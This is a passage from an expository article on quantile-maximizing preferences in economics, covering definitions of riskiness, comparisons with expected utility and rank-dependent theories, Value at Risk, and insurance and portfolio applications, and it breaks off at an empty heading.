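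For τ = 0.5, the definition gives the median-preserving spread. Abul Naga, Stapenhurst and Yalonetzky (2024), in *Inferring inequality*, report that inequality researchers use it very widely for data that can only be ranked, and they develop statistical tests for it. Suppose everyone in one town rates their health as "good", and in another town 30 percent say "poor", 40 percent "good" and 30 percent "excellent". Both medians are "good", and the second town's ratings are a median-preserving spread of the first's, no matter how far "poor" lies below "good".

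De Castro, Galvao and Nunes treat Mendelson's definition and single crossing as the same concept. Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026), in *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, also call it equivalent to Rostek's downside risk, and they include an equal quantile in both definitions. Neither Manski nor Rostek requires an equal quantile. The requirement adds nothing if the distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing, because the two functions are equal where they cross. For gambles with only a few payoffs, it can change whether one gamble counts as riskier than another. B's only quantiles are 0 and 8, not 5, so B is not a quantile-preserving spread of A, although it has more downside risk and more upside chance.

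Under a looser definition of a quantile, this pair qualifies again. In some textbooks, every value on a flat stretch of the distribution function counts as a quantile, so any number from 0 to 8 is a 0.3-quantile of B. A and B then share the 0.3-quantile 5, while A and E still share none.

Even under Mendelson's condition, two actions can each be riskier than the other. For example, B+, which pays 8 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, strongly dominates B. B is a spread of B+ because both have a median of 8 and B is more likely to pay less than 8. But B+ is also a spread of B, because both have a 0.1-quantile of 0 and B+ is more likely to pay more than 0.

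The direct remedy is to require each half of single crossing to hold strictly at some value. The riskier action must have a strictly higher chance of ending at or below some value under s, and a strictly higher chance of ending above some value over s. B meets this condition against A. If one action weakly dominates another, neither can be riskier than the other, so the definition no longer ranks A against E or B against B+. From here on, "riskier" has this strict sense.

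### Mean-preserving spreads

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, gave the definition that is standard in expected-utility theory. Y is riskier than X if Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value X takes. They proved that this is equivalent to two other conditions. One is that every chooser with a concave utility function, the kind that describes dislike of risk, finds X at least as good as Y. The other is that the running total of the gap between the distribution functions never falls below zero and ends at zero:

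∫ [G(t) − F(t)] dt ≥ 0 up to every value y, and = 0 over the whole range.

All three conditions require numerical outcomes with equal means. The minmax spread of D has a mean of 4.75 and D has a mean of 4.5, so Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition cannot compare them. If the highest payoff is 9 instead of 10, the means are equal and the spread is riskier than D under both definitions. But measuring these outcomes by their square roots gives means of 2.09 for D and 1.80 for the spread, so only the single-crossing definition still ranks the spread as riskier. Rostek leaves mean-preserving spreads aside for similar reasons. Outcomes such as careers have no mean, and neither do some numerical distributions.

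Manski describes single crossing as considerably more general than the older criterion, as do Manski and Mullahy. It is more general in that it requires neither numerical outcomes nor equal means. But both works wrongly say that all actions comparable under the older criterion also satisfy single crossing. Rothschild and Stiglitz wanted a transitive definition, so that if M is riskier than L and L is riskier than K, then M is riskier than K. They noted that two mean-preserving spreads in a row can produce a distribution that crosses the original more than once, so they left single crossing out of their general criterion.

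Comparing K and L with another action, M, illustrates this. M pays 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, and all three actions have a mean of 4. L is K with noise added to the payoff of 2, and M is L with noise added to the payoff of 6. K and L cross once, as do L and M, but K and M cross three times. Every chooser with a concave utility function finds K at least as good as M. Quantile maximizers disagree about K and M, and their choices do not follow their order of caution. They choose K for τ up to 0.25, M for τ above 0.25 and up to 0.5, K again up to 0.75, and M above that. Single crossing is therefore not transitive, and each definition of risk ranks some pairs that the other does not.

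### The risk premium

When one of the actions is a sure amount, Manski can measure the aversion to risk as well as its direction. The risk premium is how much someone could take away from the sure amount before the chooser became indifferent between it and the gamble. For a sure amount s and a gamble with distribution function G, the quantile maximizer's risk premium is

s − Q_τ(G).

The premium for A's sure 5 over B is 5 when τ is 0.3 or less, because B's quantile is then 0. For higher τ the premium is −3, so the sure payment would have to rise by 3 to match B's quantile. The premium over C is 4 when τ is 0.85 or less and −35 when τ is higher. Neither premium ever increases as τ rises, because a gamble's quantile never falls.

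For normally distributed returns, the formula depends on the spread in a simple way. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the τ-quantile is

μ + σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution, about −1.28 at τ = 0.1, 0 at τ = 0.5 and 1.28 at τ = 0.9. More spread lowers the value of an asset for choosers below the median and raises it for those above. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) considers a risky asset with a mean return of 3 percent, less than the safe return, and a standard deviation of 10 percent. A chooser with τ = 0.9 still buys it, because its 0.9-quantile is 15.8 percent. If the mean is 30 percent and the standard deviation 20 percent, even a chooser with τ = 0.1 buys the risky asset, whose 0.1-quantile of 4.4 percent is above the safe return.

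The asset with the mean of 30 percent is the riskier of the two, because it has the larger standard deviation and two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross exactly once. Its quantile is still higher than the other asset's at every τ above about 0.0035, so a riskier action can be the choice of quantile maximizers with almost any τ.

When returns are normally distributed, the median equals the mean, so a chooser with τ = 0.5 makes the same choices as someone who maximizes the average return. Manski sees no compelling theoretical reason to define τ = 0.5 as neutral toward risk on this basis, though he allows that doing so could be useful in some applications. On the menu, the median maximizer takes B and ranks C last, although C has the highest expected payoff.

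### τ as an index of risk attitude

Single crossing ranks seven of the ten pairs on the menu.

| Riskier action | Less risky action | A quantile maximizer takes the riskier one if τ is above |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.3 |
| B | D | 0.3 |
| B | E | 0.3 |
| D | A | 0.5 |
| C | A | 0.85 |
| C | D | 0.85 |
| C | E | 0.85 |

Two of the missing pairs are A with E and D with E, where E is simply worse. The last is B with C. From 0 up to 1, B's distribution function is higher, because B can pay 0 and C cannot. From 1 up to 8, C's is higher, at 0.85 against 0.3. From 8 up to 40, B's is higher again. B is more likely to end below 1 and C is more likely to end below 8, so neither is riskier than the other.

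As τ rises, the choice switches from C to B and then back to C. Choosers with τ up to 0.3 take C, because its quantile is 1 and B's is 0. Those with τ above 0.3 and up to 0.85 take B, because its quantile is 8 and C's is still 1. Those with τ above 0.85 take C, because its quantile is now 40 and B's is still 8. We therefore can't tell from a choice of C alone whether a person is very cautious or very bold.

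Even so, τ ranks all quantile maximizers by their attitude to risk. The definition of "more risk-averse" covers only pairs in which one action is riskier than the other, so a choice between B and C is not evidence either way. In the pairs it covers, a maximizer with a lower τ never strictly prefers the riskier action when one with a higher τ strictly prefers the less risky action. For any two values of τ, there is also a bet that separates them, so the comparable actions are enough to rank every maximizer.

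Rostek calls the index global because it applies to both large and small gambles, does not depend on wealth, and ranks any two people by caution. Adding a fixed sum to every payoff raises all the quantiles equally, so it changes no choice. Under expected utility, by contrast, one person can be more cautious than another over some payoffs and less cautious over others.

Manski adds that the two people need not agree on which outcomes are better. Single crossing compares distributions of utility, and each person's ranking of outcomes determines those distributions. Two people who rank careers in opposite orders can disagree about which career path is riskier, but comparing their values of τ still shows which of them is more averse to what they each consider risky.

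A person still needs some ranking of outcomes, and outcomes with several dimensions have no built-in ranking. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cares about both inflation and output. Many combinations of the two can lie at the same quantile of their joint distribution, and the distribution does not determine which is better. They therefore assume a utility function that penalizes deviations of inflation and output from their targets, as well as changes in the interest rate. For each quarter from late 1954 to mid-2025, they look for the τ that best accounts for the interest rate the Fed set. They find that the Fed has mostly been "dovish", which they associate with less concern about downside risk, with some "hawkish" periods. The estimates of τ depend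 on the assumed penalties, because a different balance between inflation and output would change the ranking of outcomes.

Rostek uses a simplified version of Medicare Part D, the US program for prescription drugs, to show how choosers with different τ insure against the same risks. The standard plan that Rostek describes had a deductible of $265, after which members paid 25 percent of their costs up to a limit of $2,400. Beyond the limit they paid everything, until their spending reached a higher threshold. In the model, everyone faces the same distribution of drug costs, and insurers charge a price equal to the costs they expect to cover. Anyone with a concave utility function would insure fully at that price, but among quantile maximizers only those with τ = 0 do so, and some buy no insurance.

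Members choose insurance for the kind of year they treat as typical, which depends on their τ. If all the plans have the same price, more cautious members choose a smaller gap in coverage for high costs and agree to pay a share of low ones, while bolder members choose help with low costs and accept the larger gap.

Manski and Mullahy show that the same mathematics can describe attitudes to inequality. They replace the distribution of one person's possible outcomes with the distribution of welfare across a population, and a planner judges each policy by a quantile of that distribution. A planner with a lower τ is more averse to inequality. As τ approaches zero, only the welfare of the worst-off person counts, which is the criterion associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

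In all these uses, downside risk measures how likely an action is to fall short of a given outcome and ignores by how much. If B's bad payoff were a loss of 1,000 instead of 0, B would still cross A once, at 5, and choosers would still switch from A to B at τ = 0.3. The premium for A over B would rise from 5 to 1,005 for those with τ up to 0.3, but a median maximizer would still choose B. Rostek therefore advises against quantile maximization for decisions where the spread of outcomes matters.

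## How this differs from expected utility with asymmetric preferences

Expected-utility theory can also describe people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. It represents this caution by the sizes of the differences between utilities, which a quantile maximizer ignores. The two kinds of caution can therefore lead to opposite choices.

### Asymmetry in the utility function

With a concave utility function, such as the square root, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Compared with A's sure 5, B offers a 0.7 chance of getting 3 more and a 0.3 chance of getting 5 less. The gain would add 0.59 to utility, and the loss would subtract 2.24. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.41 and the loss is 0.67, so the chooser takes A.

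Concave utility does not easily explain caution about small sums. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin: if someone with concave utility for wealth would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 whatever their wealth, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Rabin suspected that loss aversion partly explains caution about small sums.

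A loss-averse chooser measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and its utility function is steeper for losses, which puts a kink at that point. Suppose the reference point is 5 and losses count double. A then scores 0, B scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 × 5 = −0.9 and C scores −1.55, so A comes first. If losses counted the same as gains, C would come first with 1.85. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. *A Note on the Quantile Formulation* (2014) lists the components of the theory's later version as a reference point, an S-shaped utility function and a function that reweights probabilities.

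The outcome at which two distribution functions cross, which is 5 for A and B, depends on the pair of actions being compared, so it differs from a reference point, which belongs to the chooser. Adding 100 to every payoff moves the crossing up by 100 and doesn't change any quantile maximizer's choice. But for a loss-averse person whose reference point stays at 5, every payoff is now a gain, and C becomes the best action.

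Rabin's coin flips are also a problem for quantile maximizers. If τ is at most 0.5, the τ-quantile of a coin flip is its worse result, so the chooser turns down any flip that could lose $1,000, however large the possible gain. Rabin derived this kind of extreme preference from concavity, but here it follows directly from the quantile rule. If τ is above 0.5, the chooser accepts every coin flip, including one that risks $1 million to win $1.

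A third kind of asymmetry concerns where in a distribution the risk lies. In 1980, Menezes, Geiss and Tressler defined an increase in downside risk as a shift of risk toward low outcomes that leaves the mean and variance unchanged. People dislike all such shifts if the third derivative of their utility function is positive, as it is for the square root. A positive third derivative means the function bends less as payoffs rise, so a given spread lowers expected utility more among low payoffs than among high ones.

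For example, suppose V pays 10 with probability 0.75 and 30 with probability 0.25, while W pays 0 with probability 0.25 and 20 with probability 0.75. Both have a mean of 15 and a variance of 75, but W's less likely outcome is its lower one, while V's is its higher one. The expected square-root utility is 3.74 for V and 3.35 for W. A quadratic utility function, whose third derivative is zero, scores the two actions equally.

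Quantile maximizers choose V when τ is at most 0.25, W when τ is above 0.25 and at most 0.75, and V when τ is above 0.75. The median maximizer therefore chooses W, which has more downside risk under the 1980 definition. No pair of actions can be ranked by both that definition and strict single crossing, because the definition requires equal means and equal variances. If two distributions with equal means cross only once, one is a mean-preserving spread of the other and has the larger variance.

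### Changing only the size of an extreme outcome

If C's prize rises from 40 to 400, its expected square-root utility rises from 1.80 to 3.85, and the chooser switches from A to C. A prize of about 85 is enough. The median maximizer stays with B, because C's median is 1 whatever the prize.

The median maximizer also stays with B if B's bad payoff is −1,000, even though that cuts B's expected payoff from 5.6 to −294.4. Someone maximizing expected payoff would switch to A once B's bad payoff fell below −2. The median maximizer instead switches when the probability of the bad payoff reaches 0.5, because B's median then drops from 8 to the bad payoff. Raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.49 has no effect.

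*Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility* (Bassett, Koenker and Kordas, 2004) makes the same criticism of Value at Risk, which does not measure how large the disasters are within the tolerated probability. A common remedy is to average the worst outcomes. The average of the worst half of B's distribution is 3.2, and it falls to −596.8 when the bad payoff is −1,000.

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, reply that a tail average can miss disasters too. In their example, a possible loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks in proportion, so the average never changes. They prefer the median of the tail, which is a more extreme quantile. For example, the median of the worst 5 percent of losses is the loss that only 2.5 percent of all losses exceed. Their example does not justify how the median maximizer treats B, where the loss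 grows but its probability stays at 0.3.

Insensitivity to extremes can be an advantage when people might exaggerate. Rostek imagines a planner who asks citizens how dense a highway network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and promises to build either the mean or the median answer. The citizens' true wishes are spread evenly over the scale. If the planner uses the mean, people overstate their differences from the average. In a group of ten, someone who wants 0.48 reports 0.3, and anyone who wants less than 0.45 reports 0. If the planner uses the median, exaggerating cannot help, because moving an answer further out on the same side of the median doesn't change the median. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare than the mean for every population size, even though the planner's goal was to maximize total welfare.

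### Asymmetric penalties for a forecast

A quantile can also be described in terms of asymmetric losses, but these are penalties for a wrong forecast. As the forecast of C's payoff showed, the τ-quantile is the best guess when the penalty is τ per unit for guessing too low and 1 − τ per unit for guessing too high. The reason is that raising the guess t slightly saves τ per unit if the payoff is above t, which has probability 1 − F(t), and costs 1 − τ per unit otherwise. The expected penalty therefore changes at the rate

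(1 − τ)F(t) − τ(1 − F(t)) = F(t) − τ.

Raising the guess improves it while F(t) is below τ, so the best guess is the τ-quantile, where F(t) reaches τ. For B with τ = 0.5, the rate F(t) − τ is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 from 0 to 8, so the best guess is 8.

Manski interprets a quantile maximizer as someone who makes the best forecast of each action's outcome and picks the action with the highest forecast. The lower τ is, the more the person worries about forecasting too high an outcome.

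The penalty scores the forecast, not the action, so it does not turn the rule into expected utility. Minimizing the expected penalty across actions would mean choosing the most predictable one, and A would tie with E because both payoffs are certain. Bassett and colleagues show that an action's smallest expected penalty, over all forecasts, equals τ times the gap between its mean payoff and the average of its worst fraction τ of payoffs. For B at τ = 0.5, this measure of spread is 0.5 × (5.6 − 3.2) = 1.2. The negative of the penalty for a fixed forecast cannot serve as a utility function either, because a payoff far above the forecast would then count as worse than one just above it.

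Squaring the errors before weighting them gives a different forecast, the expectile, which Manski credits to Newey and Powell. The expectile is the mean when the weights are equal. With weights of 0.25 for guessing too low and 0.75 for guessing too high, B's expectile is 3.5.

Expectiles are closely related to loss aversion. Suppose a person's reference point is 3.5 and losses count three times as much as gains. B then offers an expected gain of 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15 and an expected loss of 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, which becomes 3.15 when tripled, so the person is indifferent between B and a sure 3.5. An expectile is the sure amount at which weighted gains and losses balance in this way, so it depends on their sizes. If B's bad payoff were −1,000, the expectile would fall to −559. A quantile balances only the chances of ending above and below it.

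### A step in utility and a step in probability

Of Manski's two ordinal rules, only utility mass is a form of expected utility. If every outcome above the target has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, an action's expected utility is its chance of beating the target, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951. This utility function is extremely asymmetric because utility changes only at the target.

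The quantile rule has its step on the probability scale instead. To see this, line up an action's possible results from worst to best and cut the line into many equally likely slices. Expected utility is the plain average over the slices:

EU = ∫ u(Q_t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, allows slices to have unequal weights that depend on their rank. An increasing function ν, with ν(0) = 0 and ν(1) = 1, gives the total weight of the worst fraction t. If an action's payoffs are x₁, x₂ and so on, from worst to best, payoff xᵢ has the weight

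ν(F(xᵢ)) − ν(F(xᵢ₋₁)),

and the worst payoff has the weight ν(F(x₁)). *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) describes two special cases. If ν(t) = t, the rule is expected utility. If utility is linear in money, it is the dual theory that Menahem Yaari published in 1987.

For a quantile maximizer, ν is 0 below τ and 1 at or above τ. With τ = 0.5, the payoff of 0 in B has weight ν(0.3) = 0, and the payoff of 8 has weight ν(1) − ν(0.3) = 1, so B's value is the utility of 8.

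Bassett and colleagues call a chooser pessimistic if ν is concave, which gives extra weight to the worst results, and optimistic if ν is convex. Averaging the worst half of the results is a pessimistic rule, and it ranks A first on the menu. A step at a level strictly between 0 and 1 is neither concave nor convex, because it gives no weight to the worst results or the best. A chooser with a low τ ignores fewer of the bad results but still ignores the very worst.

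*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) explains that in rank-dependent models, the weighting function expresses a person's attitude to risk and the utility function expresses their attitude to wealth. When the weighting function is a single step, the sizes of the utility gaps stop mattering and τ alone determines the attitude to risk. This is why De Castro and Galvao consider risk attitudes simpler in the quantile model, where one number describes them instead of a function.

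The sizes of utility differences matter again once a chooser gives weight to two quantiles instead of one. A chooser who gives half the weight to the 0.25-quantile and half to the 0.75-quantile scores A and B exactly as Hurwicz's rule does with equal weights, so the ranking of A and B again depends on the utility scale.

Nguyen uses such weights to combine the judgments of a committee whose members have different values of τ. Using a single compromise value instead can overrule every member. For example, members with τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8 both prefer V to W, but a committee that settles on τ = 0.5 chooses W. Nguyen proves that a weighted average of quantiles avoids such conflicts only if all the weight is on the members' own values of τ.

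Wang and Ziegel (2014) note in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* that Yaari's axioms exclude the quantile rule. The axioms require continuity, meaning that a tiny change in probabilities cannot make the value jump. A quantile can jump after such a change, so the quantile rule lacks the continuity Yaari assumed, although it has the rank-dependent form.

### Whether it is rational to weight by rank

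The philosopher Buchak defends rank-dependent weighting as rational, not just as a description of how people behave. For example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. Under expected-utility theory, both must have a concave utility function, although only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

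On Buchak's account, Bob has made a judgment that the theory leaves out. People decide how much they value each outcome and how likely it is, but they must also decide how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Expected-utility theory allows only one answer to that last question, which is to go by the average. Buchak adds a risk function r. For an action with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the value is

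u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, B is worth 0.49 × 8 = 3.92, so a cautious person prefers A even though their utility isn't concave. For a quantile maximizer, r(p) is 1 if p is greater than 1 − τ and 0 otherwise.

Richard Pettigrew objects that such values are poor estimates of what actions will yield. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak illustrates this with two bets on the same fair coin, one on heads and one on tails, each paying 100 or nothing. Someone who maximizes expected utility values each bet at 50, while someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak answers that the second person still never picks an action that is worse in every case, and that the result depends on squaring the errors. Without squaring, the errors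 add up to 100 for both people, and also for a median maximizer, who values each bet at 0.

Buchak's argument only partly supports the quantile rule. It gives people a reason to decide for themselves how much a chance of something better is worth. A quantile maximizer does decide this, but it can only give the chance full value or none. At τ = 0.5, it treats a 51 percent chance of the better outcome as equal to certainty and a 50 percent chance as worthless.

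### Independence

The independence axiom separates expected utility from all these alternatives. As stated in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), it requires a strict preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) describes the axiom as central to expected utility and often the most controversial.

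A median maximizer violates the independence axiom. Consider a bet that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Its median is 20, so the median maximizer prefers it to a sure 10. Now suppose that either option has a 0.2 chance of being replaced by 0. The bet then pays 20 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so its median is 0. The other option pays 10 with probability 0.8, so its median is still 10, and the median maximizer now prefers it to the bet.

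Under expected utility, mixing each option with a 20% chance of 0 can't change their order, because it multiplies both expected utilities by 0.8 and adds the same amount, 0.2 × u(0), to each.

The argument for independence is that both options carry the same 20 percent chance of nothing, so the choice matters only in the other 80 percent of cases. In those cases the person faces the original decision, and it is hard to see why the answer should change. Independence also makes decisions easier, because people can evaluate one part of a problem without the rest. The philosopher Rachael Briggs raises this point against Buchak, who accepts that giving up independence loses this advantage but maintains that other natural ways of simplifying decisions remain.

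A common reply is that the value of a gamble can depend on the gamble as a whole. Maurice Allais's paradox is the standard example. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.1u(5m) + 0.01u(0) to be greater than 0.11u(1m) and the second requires it to be smaller. Buchak finds the pattern reasonable, because only the second choice includes a guaranteed $1 million that the person would give up by taking the gamble.

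The paradox is weaker support for quantile maximization than it may seem, because no single τ produces both preferences. A quantile maximizer strictly prefers the sure $1 million only if τ is at most 0.01, and strictly prefers the 10 percent chance of $5 million only if τ is above 0.9. Manski's sequential rule can produce both preferences, for instance by comparing the 0.01-quantiles first and using the 0.95-quantiles to break ties. It then selects the sure $1 million in the second choice at the 0.01 level. The first choice is a tie at that level, and the 0.95-quantile settles it in favor of the $5 million.

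Another reply is to weaken independence. David Schmeidler argued in 1989 that the full axiom may be too strong, and limited it to comonotonic acts, meaning acts whose payoffs never rank two states of the world in opposite orders. Two crops that both yield more in wetter years are comonotonic. A crop that thrives in drought is not comonotonic with them, and planting some of it can protect the farmer against a dry year. The restriction allows a preference between two options to change when each is mixed with a third that works as a hedge, but not when the third rises and falls with the other two. Rank-dependent rules are consistent with this weaker axiom, including the quantile rule if payoffs are in money.

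The quantile rule also satisfies betweenness, which requires a person who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either option and a random draw between them. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues for betweenness and criticizes Buchak's theory for violating it. If two gambles have the same τ-quantile, their distribution functions reach τ at the same payoff. The distribution function of any mixture of the two also reaches τ there, so the mixture has the same τ-quantile.

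Wang and Ziegel show that among rank-dependent rules with linear utility, only the mean and the quantiles have this property. A rule must have it to be the best forecast under some penalty, so no other rule in that family is the best forecast under any penalty.

### What the two theories predict about insurance

In Rostek's model of drug insurance, these differences lead to different predictions about behavior. Annual drug costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the highest possible cost. A plan pays a chosen share of costs up to a chosen limit, and its price equals its average payout. Anyone with a concave utility function would buy full insurance, which costs 0.5.

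A quantile maximizer considers only the year in which costs are 1 − τ, since low costs mean high wealth. Suppose the plan pays all costs up to the limit. Raising the limit slightly adds to the price in proportion to the chance that costs exceed the limit. While the limit is below 1 − τ, raising it saves more in that year than it adds to the price. Above 1 − τ, raising it saves nothing in that year but still adds to the price, so the best limit is exactly 1 − τ.

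| τ | Costs in the year that counts | Best limit | Total paid that year: best plan | No insurance | Full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table illustrates two of Rostek's four testable predictions: only people with τ = 0 insure fully, and more cautious people buy more insurance. A third, described earlier, is that when all plans cost the same, cautious people prefer a higher limit and bolder people prefer a larger share.

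The last prediction is that people do not respond to moderate changes in one feature of a plan. The model implies that bolder people ignore the limit, although Rostek says that they ignore the share and that cautious people ignore the limit. For someone with τ = 0.8, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 at the same price changes nothing, because costs in the year that counts are only 0.2, but raising the share from 75 to 90 percent saves 0.03. Someone with τ = 0.2 benefits from both changes. That bolder people ignore the limit also fits the prediction about plans with equal prices.

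A buyer who maximizes expected utility needs to know the probability of every level of cost, while a median maximizer only needs to know what a median year costs.

Partial insurance alone would be weak evidence for the quantile model, because people with concave utility also buy less than full coverage when premiums exceed the average payout, as they usually do. A better test would keep the premium fixed and raise only the costs of the worst years. People with concave utility would then pay more for a higher coverage limit, while a median maximizer would not.

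## What happens when risks are combined, repeated or spread over time

The insurance examples involved a single cost in a single year, but most people face several risks at once and make one decision after another. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, but a quantile of a sum can be higher or lower than the sum of the quantiles.

### Two bonds and Value at Risk

Suppose a bond pays nothing if its issuer defaults, which has probability 0.04, and 100 otherwise. Its 0.05-quantile is 100, so an investor with τ = 0.05 values it as highly as a sure 100. If the investor adds a second bond with the same odds, and the defaults are independent, both bonds pay with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, so at least one defaults with probability 0.0784. This is more than 0.05, so the 0.05-quantile of the pair is 100 instead of 200.

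Value at Risk is the same quantile expressed as a loss. At the 5 percent level, it is the smallest loss that the holder has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding. It is 0 for either bond alone and 100 for the pair.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. A position that always pays at least as much as another should be no riskier, doubling a position should double its risk, and adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum. Value at Risk has these three properties but lacks the fourth, subadditivity. With ρ for the measure of risk, subadditivity requires

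ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The bonds violate it, because 100 is more than 0 + 0. If regulators required a bank to hold capital equal to its Value at Risk, the bank would need 100 for the two bonds together, but nothing if it moved each into a separate subsidiary.

The average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes does not have this problem. It is a loss of 80 for each bond and 103.2 for the pair, well below the separate bonds' total of 160. The Basel Accords, the international banking rules, now use such an average for market risk, although Value at Risk is still common for credit and operational risk.

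Value at Risk does satisfy subadditivity for some distributions. Suppose two independent assets have normally distributed returns with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The Value at Risk at 5 percent is 16.4 for each asset and 23.3 for the pair, which is less than the sum of the two. Subadditivity fails for the bonds because each bond's chance of default is just below the 5 percent cut-off.

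Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, prove that a family of measures that includes Value at Risk always satisfies a weaker form of subadditivity. For Value at Risk, the tolerated probabilities are added along with the losses. The pair's Value at Risk at 10 percent can't exceed the sum of the two bonds' values at 5 percent, because the total loss exceeds that sum only if at least one bond's loss exceeds its own 5 percent value, and the probability of that is at most 10 percent.

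The same arithmetic lets quantile maximizers divide a risk so that each ignores their share. Suppose two people with τ = 0.05 together face a 7 percent chance of losing 100. If they split the event into two equally likely parts and each bears the full loss in one part, each has a 3.5 percent chance of losing 100 and ignores it, although the total loss is unchanged.

An investor with 100 to spend could also put half into each bond. This reduces the chance of losing everything from 4 percent to 0.16 percent, but it raises the chance of losing something to 7.84 percent. The 0.05-quantile is 50 for the split and 100 for a single bond, so the investor with τ = 0.05 buys only one. A person who maximizes the expected square root of money prefers the split, which gives 9.76, compared with 9.60 for a single bond.

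Rostek replies that Artzner and colleagues judged Value at Risk by the concerns of people who maximize an average and also dislike spread. A quantile maximizer has no preference for diversification as such, so Rostek advises against using the rule where spread matters. Rostek's account of the rule is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to using Value at Risk as a constraint. A bank that requires a 0.05-quantile of at least 100 would reject the split and allow the single bond, even if it then maximized the mean.

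### When quantile maximizers diversify

Quantile maximizers sometimes diversify, because a mixture can have a higher quantile than any of its parts. In the bond example, those with τ above 0.0016 and up to 0.04 choose the split because its τ-quantile is 50, while that of a single bond is 0.

They do not, however, mix a risky asset with a safe one. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, consider an investor who puts a share w into an asset with a safe return r and the rest into an asset with a random return R. The quantile of the portfolio's return is

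w r + (1 − w) Q_τ(R).

This is a straight line in w, so its highest point is at one end. The investor puts everything into the safe asset if r is above Q_τ(R) and everything into the risky one if r is below it. If the two are equal, every mix is equally good.

Suppose the safe return is 2 percent and the risky return is normal, with a mean of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. A quantile maximizer switches from the safe asset to the risky one at τ = 0.382, so an investor with τ = 0.38 holds only the safe asset and one with τ = 0.39 holds only the risky one. In standard portfolio theory, which trades off mean against variance, a slightly bolder investor would hold only slightly more of the risky asset.

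With two risky assets, the best portfolio depends on τ and on how bad each asset's worst case is. The table gives the best portfolios that de Castro and colleagues found for independent assets with uniformly distributed payoffs.

| Range of one asset | Range of the other | Best portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Half in each for τ up to 0.5, then all in either one |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | Half in each for τ up to 0.25, then all in the 0-to-2 asset |
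| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | A mix for τ below 0.5, then all in the 0-to-1 asset |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | All in the 0.5-to-1 asset at every τ |

When both assets have the same worst case, an investor with a low enough τ always diversifies, because a mixed portfolio comes close to that worst case only if both assets do badly. At τ = 0.1, for example, the half-and-half mix in the top row has a quantile of 0.22, compared with 0.1 for either asset alone. At high τ, a single asset is better, because the mix does very well only if both assets do. The mix's 0.9-quantile is 0.78, compared with 0.9 for one asset.

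Cautious investors put half their money into the 0-to-1 asset even though the 0-to-2 asset dominates it. In the bottom row, the assets' worst payoffs are so far apart that mixing them never helps. In another example, one asset pays between 0.5 and 1.5, with 40 percent of the probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and the other pays between 0 and 1. Investors then diversify only if their τ is in a middle range.

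De Castro and colleagues also computed the best portfolios of US stocks, bonds and one-month Treasury bills, using monthly data from 1980 to 2016. The best portfolio was all bills at low τ, all stocks at high τ, and a mix in between. The risk-averse expected-utility and mean-variance investors in the comparison always diversified. De Castro and colleagues point out that real investors often hold fewer assets than standard theory recommends, which fits the quantile model. However, the model predicts this only for investors whose τ leads them to concentrate, and holding few assets does not by itself show that an investor maximizes a quantile.

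Research from 2025 extends the problem to investors who adjust their portfolios over time to improve one part of the distribution of returns. On data not used to fit the policies, the policy aimed at low quantiles gave the best protection against large losses and the highest return relative to its volatility, while the policy aimed at high quantiles earned the highest average return. Most of the advantage over portfolios that simply respond to volatility came in periods when the size of possible losses was especially uncertain.

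### Paying for more draws

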